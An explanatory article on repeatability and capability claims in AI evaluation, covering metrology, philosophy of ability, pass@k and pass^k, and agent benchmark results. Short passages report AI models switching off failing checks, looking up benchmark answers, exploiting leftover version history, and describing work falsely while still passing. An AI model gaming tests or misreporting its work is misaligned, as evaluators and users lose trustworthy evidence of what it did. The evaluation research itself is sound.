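# Repeatability in AI evaluation: telling a one-time success from a reliable capability

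## What it means to repeat an AI test

AI evaluation tests what AI systems can do. Evaluators give a system a task, such as repairing a program or answering a chemistry question, and score the result. Companies use the scores to choose products and governments use them to judge risks, so both need to know how well one result predicts the next. Repeating the test is the usual way to find out, though "repeating" can mean several things.

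A single success, even an undisputed one, doesn't show how reliably an AI system can repeat it. Suppose a programming assistant finds and repairs a fault that had defeated the maintainers of a large program for months. It may be able to repair such faults nine times in ten, or it may have opened the right file by luck and would fail on the next twenty attempts. Suppose also that a purchasing assistant talks a parts supplier into taking $400 off a $2,000 order. It may be a good negotiator, or it may have found a badly written discount rule that the supplier will correct tomorrow.

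### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A run is one attempt by a system at one task, from the start to the scored result. Another common word for a run is "trial", which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The score should depend on what the system achieved, not on what it reported. For example, a flight-booking system may announce that it has booked the flight, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

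The success rate is the share of runs that succeed, for one task or averaged over a set. An average of 50% may come from a system that always solves the same half of the tasks, or from one that solves every task half the time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which a group of researchers sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the difference matters in practice because engineers can work on the failing tasks, or keep the system away from them, only if the same tasks fail every time.

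Many recent tests evaluate agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, defines an agent as a system that uses tools such as a web browser, makes decisions one after another in a loop, and works out for itself how to do the task. The software around the model, which includes its prompts, tools, memory and number of permitted attempts, is called the harness or scaffold. Any test of an agent also tests its harness, which can affect the result a great deal. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, one of its earlier models, first scored 42% on a benchmark named CORE-Bench. The same model scored 95% after researchers corrected faults in the tasks and the grading and moved it to a less restrictive harness.

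Even with the harness fixed, the same model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks among the candidates at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely candidate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs still vary at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely candidate, for instance because the company that serves the model processes requests in batches. It advises evaluators to run each test item several times. In an agent, small differences also grow because each step builds on the one before. In *New Paper*, a summary of their tests of agents built on 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report that agents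 able to solve a task often failed it on another attempt under identical conditions.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Other sciences have long had a vocabulary for this problem. The standard reference is the International Vocabulary of Metrology (the science of measurement), or VIM, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Its terms rest on precision, which JCGM, in *[VIM3] 2.15 measurement precision*, defines as the closeness of agreement between values from replicate measurements under specified conditions. Precise measurements can still be wrong, as when a kitchen scale reads three grams too heavy every time.

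Repeatability is precision when the conditions stay the same. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.20 repeatability condition of measurement* lists the conditions: the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the measurements taken close together in time. Reproducibility is precision when conditions such as the location, operators or measuring system differ. JCGM adds that a specification should state, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

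The terms apply fairly easily to software, because one can think of an experimental result in computing as a measurement of a virtual object, as *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body of computer scientists, explains. A team that runs the same model in the same harness on the same tasks twice in one afternoon and compares the scores is measuring repeatability. If a second team runs the test on its own machines, or the first team rewords the prompts, the comparison measures reproducibility. Neither term implies that the system performs well, since a system that fails every run has perfect repeatability.

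Both are matters of degree and can be measured. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, did this for a program that grades essays by language learners. The same version of the program had eight published scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four came from teams that had kept conditions as close to identical as they could, but those four still ranged from 0.680 to 0.726. Much of the field would consider an improvement of that size impressive. Belz summarised the spread of all eight scores with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was about 3.8% after corrections for the small sample.

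That figure mixes the scatter that would appear anyway with the effect of changing teams and machines. Belz therefore recommends measuring repeatability first, as a baseline. Analytical chemists have a formula for the same idea, which Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, quotes from a textbook:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation of results within one laboratory, s_L is the standard deviation due to differences between laboratories, and s_R is the total standard deviation to expect when results come from different laboratories. Suppose a benchmark score has a standard deviation of 2 points within one laboratory, and differences between laboratories have a standard deviation of 3 points. Then s_R is the square root of 4 + 9, or about 3.6 points, so a laboratory that looks only at its own repeats will underestimate the uncertainty in its score.

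Computer scientists have used the same words differently, sometimes with opposite meanings. Plesser traces one usage to the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout, for whom reproducing a result meant running the same software on the same data and getting the same answer. In that tradition, replicating a result meant writing new software from the published description. ACM at first used the two words the other way round. An independent team replicated a result if it used the original authors' materials, and reproduced it if it built its own. ACM later swapped the definitions to agree with other sciences, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records, so the same word can mean opposite things in papers with ACM badges from 2019 and 2021. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists eight such terms, often with conflicting meanings.

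The metrologists' usage of "repeatability" suits AI tests better. The term has no definite meaning until someone lists the conditions, and with AI systems, most disagreements turn out to be about those conditions.

### Reruns and second uses

An evaluator can run an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computing environment, then reset the test by deleting the copy and making a fresh one. A rerun is a new run from the same starting state, with every effect of the earlier run undone. Undoing every effect takes some care. Anthropic found that in some of its internal tests Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history that earlier runs had left in the code. Those later runs were not reruns because they started from a different state, and their scores were too high.

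The people, markets and targets that an AI system acts on usually cannot be returned to their earlier state. A clerk remembers an argument, a large purchase moves a share price, and a company that finds an intruder in its network closes the security hole. A new attempt made after such changes is a second use of the system, and its conditions may be quite different from those of a rerun.

Metrologists can usually ignore the difference, because weighing an object does not change it. But objects can change between measurements. One of Belz's examples is a neck ring in the British Museum with seven recorded weights, ranging from 87.2 to 92 grams. The largest drop came from a 1991 treatment that removed dirt and corrosion. Museum staff can weigh the cleaned ring again and again with excellent repeatability, but they will learn nothing more about the ring as it was before the treatment. In many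 AI feats, the system's success changes the thing it worked on, much as the cleaning changed the ring.

The purchasing assistant shows how this can go wrong. Say that the supplier promises to match any rival's published price, and that in January the assistant gets its $400 discount by citing a clearance offer that has already expired. The rule does not mention expired offers, so the clerk agrees. To find out whether this was luck, engineers at the workshop that owns the assistant build a copy of the ordering system, with a language model as the clerk. They run the January order twenty times, resetting the copy before each run, and the assistant gets the discount in 18 runs, or 90%. A second team builds its own copy and gets 17 out of 20. On this evidence, the result is repeatable and reproducible, so the workshop budgets for savings of $3,960 on eleven more monthly orders, at 90% of $400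 each.

In February the clerk refuses because the supplier's manager saw the January invoice and added the word "current" to the price-matching rule. The assistant tries the same argument every month until December and saves nothing.

Both teams counted correctly. The 90% figure is how often the assistant succeeds under January's rule with a clerk who has not met the argument before, and it would probably hold for the first order at another supplier with the same rule. The mistake was to read a success rate across reruns as a success rate across months. More reruns would not have helped, because each would have reset the supplier to how it was in January. The engineers could have let the simulated clerk remember earlier orders and let a simulated manager revise the rules. That test would have been closer to a second use, but its result would have depended on their guess about how a real manager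 behaves.

The gap is much smaller for the programming assistant. Evaluators can restore the program to its state before the repair and have the assistant fix the same fault again. In real use that fault is gone, but fixing it is unlikely to have made the next one harder. The success rate over reruns on many different faults is therefore a reasonable guide to how the assistant will do next month. A second use can even be easier than the first, if the assistant leaves good notes in the code or the clerk comes to like the customer. How well a rerun can stand in for a second use depends on what the first success changed, which the test score doesn't measure.

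### Three claims from one success

People cite a single success as evidence for three different claims: that the task is possible, that the system succeeds at a certain rate, and that it will keep succeeding.

One genuine success shows that something is possible. The January invoice proves that an automated buyer could get $400 off that order from that supplier, and later refusals don't change that. The proof would fail, however, if the system turned out to have done something else. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of models that look up benchmark answers online or switch off the checks they are failing. A success of that kind shows only that the check was weak.

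One success is weak evidence of how often a system succeeds. A system that completes a task in only 5% of runs will still succeed on one first attempt in twenty, and developers are more likely to announce that success than the nineteen failures. The Princeton researchers therefore ask evaluators not to present single-run results as establishing reliable capability. Evaluators also need to state what a success rate covers. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of one benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions, and a good estimate of one may be a poor estimate of the other. Rerunning a single task can measure the success rate on that task very precisely and still leave the wider rate almost unknown.

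The claim that a system will keep succeeding needs different evidence, because it concerns the world as well as the system. Anthropic describes how developers turn tasks that once measured "Can we do this at all?" into regression tests that measure "Can we still do this reliably?" They run these tests after each change to the system to catch anything the change has broken. Because the tasks stay fixed, such tests would have missed the purchasing assistant's problem, which was that the supplier changed while the assistant did not. The assistant would have passed a test built on the January copy of the supplier in nearly every month of a year in which the real supplier turned it down eleven times.

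## What a system must do to count as having a capability

Two engineers at the workshop could look at the same twelve orders, agree on every result, and still disagree about whether the purchasing assistant can negotiate a discount. One might cite the January invoice and the 90% success rate across reruns, while the other cites the eleven refusals that followed. They disagree about which results count as evidence because they mean different things by "can".

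Philosophers have long argued about what it means to have an ability. *Agents' Abilities* (Jaster, 2020) traces the main positions to two largely separate debates, one about free will and one about the logic of "can" and "must". Philosophers and cognitive scientists have recently applied these ideas to AI.

The distinction in this literature between generic and specific abilities settles part of the engineers' dispute. A generic ability (some philosophers say "general") is an ability to do a kind of thing, and a specific ability is an ability to do it on one particular occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the generic ability to serve but lacks the specific ability until she is at the service line with a racquet and ball. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to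 Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) is about generic abilities. It analyses claims like "Jian can hit a home run" rather than "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch".

In February the purchasing assistant could not get $400 off at that supplier, so it lacked the specific ability to do so. Whether it has a generic ability to negotiate is harder to decide.

### Success in some conditions

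The most permissive view is that a system can do something if it does it under at least some conditions. Jaster calls this possibilism, because it treats "she can dance" as "it is possible that she dances, given certain facts". Her example is a dancer with a broken leg. There is no possible situation in which the dancer dances tonight if we hold the broken leg fixed, but there are many if we hold only her training fixed. Possibilism therefore explains how an injury can take away a specific ability and leave the generic ability intact.

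The view also fits how engineers talk about AI. A model that fails a task under one prompt often succeeds under another, and engineers then conclude that it could do the task all along. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners hold a version of possibilism that requires reliable success. On this version, a model can do something if it succeeds reliably across many questions under at least one set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of sampling the output.

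Their imaginary model UNIFORM shows why the demand for reliability is needed. UNIFORM ignores its input and picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its vocabulary, with equal chances. If the vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens, the chance that UNIFORM produces one particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10^47. Because that chance isn't zero, there are possible situations in which UNIFORM answers a medical question correctly or repairs a faulty program. Without the demand for reliability, a possibilist has to accept that UNIFORM can do both.

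The philosopher Anthony Kenny made a similar complaint about people in the 1970s. A hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in his life, Kenny argued, and still lack the ability to hit it. Kenny also had a logical objection, which uses a pack of cards lying face down. Anyone can pick a card that is red or black. Nobody can pick a red card on request, except by luck, and nobody can pick a black one. Possibility works differently. In any possible situation where you pick a card that is red or black, you pick a red card or you pick a black card, so at least one of those must be possible too. With ◇ for "it is possible that", the rule is:

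◇(A or B) → (◇A or ◇B)

The rule holds for possibility but not for ability. A multiple-choice test works like the card example. A model that guesses can always choose one of the four options, one of which is correct, but it doesn't follow that the model can choose the correct one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can avoid this problem by defining ability by a set of possible situations rather than a single one.

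### Success in enough cases

On Jaster's "success view", ability depends on the proportion of relevant possible situations in which someone succeeds. For ordinary actions, the relevant situations are roughly those in which the person intends to perform the action. Kenny's darts player intends to hit the bullseye on every throw and nearly always misses, so he lacks the ability despite his one hit.

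Defining ability by the proportion of successes also allows for degrees of ability. Jaster imagines two weather forecasters, Fred and Ted, who are both right more than half the time, but Fred is far more reliable. A possibilist has trouble ranking them, because each is right in some normal situations. On the success view, Fred is better because he is right in more of them.

An older idea, the conditional analysis, is that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. A good golfer who misses an easy putt is a problem for this analysis, because she tried and failed, yet she is surely able to make putts like that. The success view allows for one miss among many successes.

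The proportion covers possible cases, including ones that never happen, so nobody can calculate it directly from a record of attempts. Kenny's player would have a perfect record if he hit the bull with his first dart and then gave up the game. The success rate an evaluator measures is a good estimate of the proportion only if the runs are a fair sample of the relevant cases.

Jaster argues that how large the proportion must be depends on context, because ability comes in degrees. A child who gets half her serves in counts as able to play tennis at a family picnic, but perhaps not at a county trial. Harding and Sharadin, who credit the demand for reliability to Ernest Sosa and John Greco among others, add that the threshold also depends on the capability. They note that with a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, any situation in which the model does it may be a concern. A travel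 company would not say that a system can book flights if it succeeded in one run out of 200, but a bank might well say that a system with the same success rate at breaking into its network can do so.

### Success for the right reason

Harding and Sharadin's main human example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. They use him to set out three requirements for an account of AI capabilities.

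One requirement for having a capability is reliability. If Kevin correctly calls one vase a forgery, he may have guessed. Testing him on a range of vases gives better evidence of whether he can detect forgeries.

They also want an account to separate competence from performance. Kevin may fail to spot a forgery because he is distracted or the room is badly lit, but he still has the skill. Language models are very sensitive to their conditions, so a failure may reflect the prompt or the harness rather than a lack of capability. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score jumped when only the test and the harness had changed, so the model was no more capable than before.

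The remaining requirement is non-coincidence, and it is the hardest to meet. Kevin may sort every vase correctly in a long test and still be unable to detect forgeries. He may have seen all the vases before and memorised their labels, or he may be separating battered vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the battered ones happen to be the forgeries. Harding and Sharadin cite a real case from work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. BERT did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on new examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

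Kevin's perfect score is awkward for anyone who judges ability by the share of successes. They can reply that the relevant cases include unfamiliar vases, and that Kevin would fail on those. This reply works, but someone must first suspect that the familiar vases are special. Harding and Sharadin accept that memory and shortcuts can amount to a real ability if they always work for Kevin. If he had memorised every Ming vase in existence, they would say he could detect forgeries, though by an unusual method.

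### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin revive the conditional analysis and adapt it to machines in order to rule out coincidence. On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds in doing X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. They call such output "trying" for convenience and don't claim that the model has intentions or a will.

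They propose a test, based only on behaviour, of whether a system is trying to do a task. The output should change when evaluators alter the input in ways that matter to the task, and stay the same when the alterations don't matter.

Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. If the user changes 23 to 24, a model that was adding would answer 58, but this one still answers 57 because it is only repeating the number it was given. Now suppose the user instead tells the model to answer 23 + 34 with a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to choose 57. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" would help show that the model wasn't adding, because the sum stays the same but the model will probably choose a different number.

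A model can try to do something and fail, as when it consistently works through sums but forgets to carry. Evaluators can therefore measure how often a model tries separately from how often it succeeds when it tries. Suppose a model receives 200 sums, refuses or changes the subject on 60, and gets 133 of the other 140 right. Its overall success rate is 66.5%, but it succeeds in 95% of the cases where it tries. Harding and Sharadin would discard the 60 non-attempts, repeat the exercise under several sets of background conditions, and credit the model with the capability if it succeeds reliably in at least one of them. They warn that the result deserves less trust when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

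The distinction between how often a model tries and how often it succeeds when it tries helps explain what safety training does. Developers often train models on people's preferences between possible answers, which makes the models much less likely to produce hate speech, but a little further training or a clever prompt can undo the effect. Harding and Sharadin conclude that such training mostly changes how often a model tries and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it does. Asking a model to reason step by step, by contrast, raises its chance of success when it tries.

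Trying also matters when the bar for reliability is very low. If a single possible success were enough, UNIFORM would have every harmful capability. But it fails the test for trying, because its output changes as much when someone rewords a question as when someone asks a different one.

The same account applies to specific abilities if evaluators test only under the conditions of a particular deployment. If Kevin works for an auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has memorised, he has the specific ability to detect forgeries there, though he lacks the generic ability. Conversely, if a company puts a perfect content filter around a model that can write hate speech, the model keeps its generic ability but has no specific ability to deliver hate speech to the company's users.

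An objection to the old conditional analysis also applies to this one. The philosopher Keith Lehrer described a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to, so he cannot take one. Harding and Sharadin consider a model whose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get it to try to produce hate speech. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability, even if it remained true that the model would succeed if it tried. One repair they consider is to ask whether any action open to the model would lead to success. For a text model, they would judge how open an action is by the probability that the model produces text that counts as that action.

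The behavioural test has limits too. It cannot distinguish between two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so evaluators have almost no irrelevant details to vary. It is also unclear how much rewording would rule out a memorised answer. Harding and Sharadin expect that evaluators will sometimes have to examine the model's internal workings.

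### Capability as a curve

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, prefer to describe a capability by how the chance of success changes with the conditions. They regard capabilities as dispositions, which are stable properties defined by what would happen in certain circumstances. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would probably break if someone hit it hard enough, and the way to measure its fragility is to find out how hard. In the same way, a model's arithmetic capability is a relation between the demands of a sum and the chance that the model gets it right. They write that chance as

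p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour of interest (here, a correct answer), π stands for the relevant features of the task and setting, and θ stands for the properties of the system.

To measure a disposition, evaluators must first decide which system they are testing, because a bare model and the same model with tools and filters are different systems with different dispositions. They then hypothesize which features of the task affect success, such as the number of digits in a sum, the number of steps and the amount of carrying. Next they find a way to measure those features independently of the system's performance. Finally, they hold the system fixed, vary the features, and measure how the probability of success changes.

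An average score leaves most of this out. Voudouris and colleagues imagine someone with no theory of heat trying to measure the temperature of a cup of tea. She dips eight things into it (a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and several tubes of unknown liquid) and counts how many react. Five do, so she reports the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the score also depends on which things she used.

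An average score can hide how a model's accuracy changes with difficulty. Suppose two models each score 50% on an arithmetic test with equal numbers of two-digit, four-digit and six-digit sums. One gets 90%, 50% and 10% right as the sums get longer, while the other gets 50% right at every length. The first model will probably fail on nearly all eight-digit sums. The second may not, but its flat scores suggest that something other than length decides whether it succeeds, perhaps whether it has seen the sum before. The curve of accuracy against length can therefore also hint that a model's successes are coincidental.

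Voudouris and colleagues are equally critical of a more sophisticated method, item response theory, when evaluators use it without a theory of the task. The method comes from the design of exams for people. In its simplest version, each system has an ability a, each question has a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is

p = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

A system has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and about a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. But evaluators usually estimate ability and difficulty from the same table of right and wrong answers. A question then counts as difficult only because many systems failed it, and a system's estimated ability can shift when evaluators add other systems to the table.

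The dispositional account is hard to apply because, as Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a mature theory of what makes tasks difficult for AI systems. Evaluators can gauge the difficulty of a sum by counting its digits, but it is much less obvious what to count in a negotiation. The method is most useful where evaluators have at least a rough idea of what makes a task harder, which they do not yet have for many of the capabilities people care about.

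### "It succeeded once, so it can"

These accounts give different verdicts on the inference that people draw when a system does something remarkable. Set out in full, it runs:

1. In this run, the system did X.
2. Whatever a system does, it is able to do on that occasion.
3. So the system was able to do X in this run.
4. If a system was able to do X in one run, it has the capability to do X.
5. So the system has the capability to do X.

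Even a report that a system did X needs care, because the system may have produced the right output without doing X. For example, a model instructed to output 57 can give the sum of 23 and 34 without adding them.

Philosophers disagree about whether doing something always shows that you were able to do it. The logician Peter Geach thought it was obvious that "what a man does he can do". Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, observes that this seems right after someone has sunk a putt or surfed a wave. Before the event, though, "I can surf that wave" is a strong claim because it implies that surfing it is within my control, which a fluke does not show. Boylan (2021), in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, accepts the past-tense inference from "she did it" to "she was able to do it" but rejects the general principle.

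Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, defends the principle that success is enough for ability and rejects the idea that ability requires control. His evidence comes from how people judge the probability of ability claims. For example, how likely is it that a weak darts player can hit the bullseye with his next throw? The answer should be close to zero if ability requires control, but at least as high as his chance of hitting it if success is enough.

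Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and Possibility*, argues that the word "ability" is ambiguous, and that an accidental success is enough on only one of its two readings. The other, stronger reading requires being able to do the thing as the result of a decision, according to the abstract of a talk on the same argument published by the Australian National University. In a blog post, *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz separates two demands on an ability. Robustness means succeeding reliably in varied circumstances, and control means being able to guarantee success without relying on favourable ones. In January the purchasing assistant's success was robust across reruns of one order, but it relied on a badly written rule, so the assistant had little control.

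An evaluator can accept Geach's principle and still reject the conclusion, because the weakest step is the inference from one run to a capability. Only a possibilist who sets no bar for reliability can accept that step. Jaster can grant that the darts player had a specific ability to hit the bull on his lucky throw, but she denies that one hit gives him the generic ability. Harding and Sharadin also accept that, in one sense, a model must be able to do what it has just done, but they think evaluators are asking about a different sense, which requires the model to succeed reliably when it tries. Voudouris and colleagues treat one success as a single result at one point on the curve.

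One can reject the inference without treating every unexpected success as luck. Kirley (2022), in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, warns against confusing a surprising success with a fluke. The maintainers may be astonished when the programming assistant repairs a fault they had been unable to fix for months, but their surprise is not evidence of how the assistant found it.

### "It cannot do it again, so it never could"

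Sceptics sometimes argue in the other direction:

1. The system did X once, but it cannot do X now.
2. If a system has a capability, it can exercise it again.
3. So the system never had the capability to do X.

Something can have a capability even if it can use it only once. A match can't be lit again after it has burned, but it was able to light. A honeybee that stings a person was able to sting, even though it usually dies afterward because its barbed sting stays in the skin.

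We can test whether matches of a certain make can light by striking 100 from the same box. If 97 light, the next one very probably can too, even though each match can light only once. The evidence comes from similar matches rather than repeated trials of one match.

Matches also show the limits of what we can infer from one success. If 98 of every 100 matches in a damp box fail, one that lights was able to light, at least in Geach's sense, but it is poor evidence about the rest of the box. It may even have lit by luck, only because someone happened to strike it unusually hard.

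None of the accounts requires a capability to last. For a possibilist, a system has a capability if it succeeds in just one situation, and later failures do not change that. Jaster counts possible cases, which need not follow one another in time. Harding and Sharadin can treat later failures as poor performance under new conditions, provided that the system has not changed. Voudouris and colleagues hold the system fixed when they measure it, so striking a burnt match does not test what the unburnt match was disposed to do.

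The sceptic can repair the argument by adding the premise that nothing relevant has changed since the success. Evaluators can make this true for reruns by starting each one from the same state. If a system succeeds once and then fails 50 such reruns, it is fair to conclude that it never had a reliable capability. But the premise is usually false for second uses.

Striking a match uses it up, but an AI system often stays the same while its circumstances change. The purchasing assistant was the same in February as in January, but the supplier's rule had changed. (Similarly, some feats depend on people who have not encountered them before.) To learn more about the assistant, the engineers would need to try it on other suppliers, which they should choose based on the capability they have in mind. Harding and Sharadin make the same point about Kevin, whose success with Yuan dynasty vases is evidence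 about Ming vases only if the two are similar enough.

If the engineers mean only that the assistant can get discounts from suppliers with January's rule and a clerk who hasn't heard the argument before, the reruns support the claim and the later refusals are irrelevant. The claim that the assistant can negotiate discounts is broader, because it also covers suppliers with carefully worded rules. The workshop's only evidence about those suppliers comes from February onwards, when the assistant failed eleven times at a single supplier.

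## Running the same task many times

The workshop's engineers reran the January order 20 times, and the purchasing assistant got the discount in 18. At that 90% success rate, they could expect roughly 90 discounts in another hundred reruns. They might also want to know how likely the assistant is to get the discount at least once in several tries, or to get it every time, and evaluators have a separate measure for each.

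### At least once, or every time

The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. If a task has a known success rate p and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

In practice nobody knows p. An evaluator has n runs, of which c succeeded, and estimates the two measures by counting:

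pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formulas treat the k runs as a random draw from the n runs. Of the possible draws, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. The 20 reruns of the January order form 190 pairs. One pair consists of the two failures and 153 consist of two successes, so pass@2 is 189/190, or 99.5%, and pass^2 is 153/190, or 80.5%. Pass^5 falls to 55%.

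Putting the measured success rate into the first pair of formulas is simpler but gives a biased answer. Suppose a task has a true success rate of 50%, so its true pass^2 is 0.25, and an evaluator runs it twice. A quarter of the time both runs succeed, and squaring the measured rate gives 1. Half the time one succeeds, which gives 0.25, and a quarter of the time neither does, which gives 0. The average is 0.375, 50% higher than the true value. The counting formula gives 1 when both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, so it averages exactly 0.25.

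*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) credits the pass@k formula to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and others on language models that write code, and the pass^k formula to the 2024 paper by Shunyu Yao and others that introduced τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. Each measure suits the kind of work it came from. A programmer can ask a model for ten versions of a function, run the same tests on each and keep one that passes. Pass@10 is the right measure there, as long as the tests are sound and ten attempts are affordable.

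An airline that lets an agent issue refunds unattended gets one attempt per customer. The ordinary success rate estimates the share of customers who will get the right refund, and pass^k estimates the probability that the agent will handle the same request correctly for all k customers who make it.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents both average 60% on a benchmark. The first always solves the same 60% of tasks and never the rest. The second has a 60% chance of solving each task on any run. With five runs per task, the first agent's pass@5 and pass^5 are both 0.60, because extra runs never change its result. The second agent's pass@5 is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 0.99, and its pass^5 is 0.6^5, or about 0.08.

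Evaluators therefore have to calculate the measures for each task and then average them. Raising the first agent's overall 60% to the fifth power would give 0.08 instead of the correct 0.60.

The two agents are the extreme cases. For any agent with average success rate a, pass^k is between a^k and a, and pass@k is between a and 1 − (1 − a)^k. Both measures equal a if the agent always solves the same tasks, while pass^k is at its lowest and pass@k at its highest if the agent has the same chance on every task. A wide gap between the two measures therefore means that much of the agent's average comes from tasks it solves only some of the time.

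The second agent is better for someone who can check results and try again, because it will solve nearly every task within five attempts. The two agents fail equally often on single unattended attempts, but the first agent's failures are easier to manage because they always occur on the same tasks.

### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

Li and colleagues at Microsoft found both profiles in real models. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-bench, has 507 support tasks set in retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's IT department and a consultancy. An agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses software tools to look up and change records. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The run succeeds only if the request appears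 in the booking.

Li and colleagues tested 18 models with 20 runs per task, or 10,140 runs for each model. Every run began with a fresh copy of the records. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in some runs | Tasks passed in no run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
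| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-5.4 passed all 20 runs on 128 of the 507 tasks, or 25.25%. If it had the same 65.36% chance on every task, it would pass all 20 runs of a given task about 0.02% of the time, and probably no task would show a perfect record. Its successes are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, but it still passed some runs and failed others on 334 tasks, about two-thirds of the benchmark. The published totals imply that it succeeded in about 61% of the runs on those 334 tasks, so for most of the benchmark a single run is a poor guide to the next one.

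GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 resemble the two imaginary agents. Their averages are less than a point apart, but Astra nearly always repeats its result, good or bad. It has only 129 tasks in the middle column, while Kimi-K3 has 408. Kimi-K3 solved 476 tasks at least once, compared with 360 for Astra, but Astra solved more than three times as many on every attempt.

The published pass^20 figures seem to come from two different methods. Li and colleagues mostly raise each task's measured success rate to the 20th power (p^20), because the counting formula gives zero to any task with fewer than 20 successes and so cannot separate models on hard tasks. With p^20, a task that an agent passed 19 times out of 20 adds 0.36 to the total instead of nothing. This raises GPT-5.4's pass^20 to 30.62%, compared with 25.25% by counting. Claude Opus 5's published figure of 47.53% matches 241 out of 507, so it seems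 to come from counting. The counts in the table allow a fairer comparison between models.

Even a perfect record on a task leaves some doubt about an agent's true success rate. An agent that succeeds 86% of the time would pass 20 runs in a row about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 99%, an evaluator would need 299 successes in a row.

A high pass@20 is also less useful here than it would be for a programmer with a set of tests. Li and colleagues looked at 79,853 failed runs from 12 models. In 80.88% of them the agent had changed at least one record and ended the conversation normally, and in 67.24% it had done both and the last tool it used had not reported an error. A company that judged by these signs would have accepted most of the failures. The benchmark can pick out the one good run in 20 because it has the correct final database, which a company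 dealing with a new request does not have. The agent also left an extra, unwanted change in the records in 43.30% of the failures. In real use the next attempt would start from those altered records, so it would not be a rerun of the same task.

The 20 runs also differ because a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the customer and words its answers differently each time. Li and colleagues point out that they are therefore measuring how agents cope with a range of conversations rather than one fixed conversation. The simulated customer also sometimes states facts it wasn't given. Two other models, acting as judges, flagged 6.33% of its follow-up messages for this, although two human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of 60 flags. The judges flagged 1.71% of messages in conversations with Claude Opus 5 and 10.35% in those with GPT-5.4, so the simulated customer may account for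 a little of the difference in the two models' measured consistency.

Li and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They wrote the tasks from private support cases and do not claim that these are representative of office work. The customer never loses patience or changes its mind. On 477 of the tasks, nothing checks what the agent tells the customer, so an agent can do the work correctly, describe it falsely, and still pass.

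### Measuring consistency

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the consistency of an agent's results separately from its success rate. The final version, published at the machine learning conference ICML, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, compared with 14 in an earlier summary.

They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, they reworded each instruction in five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

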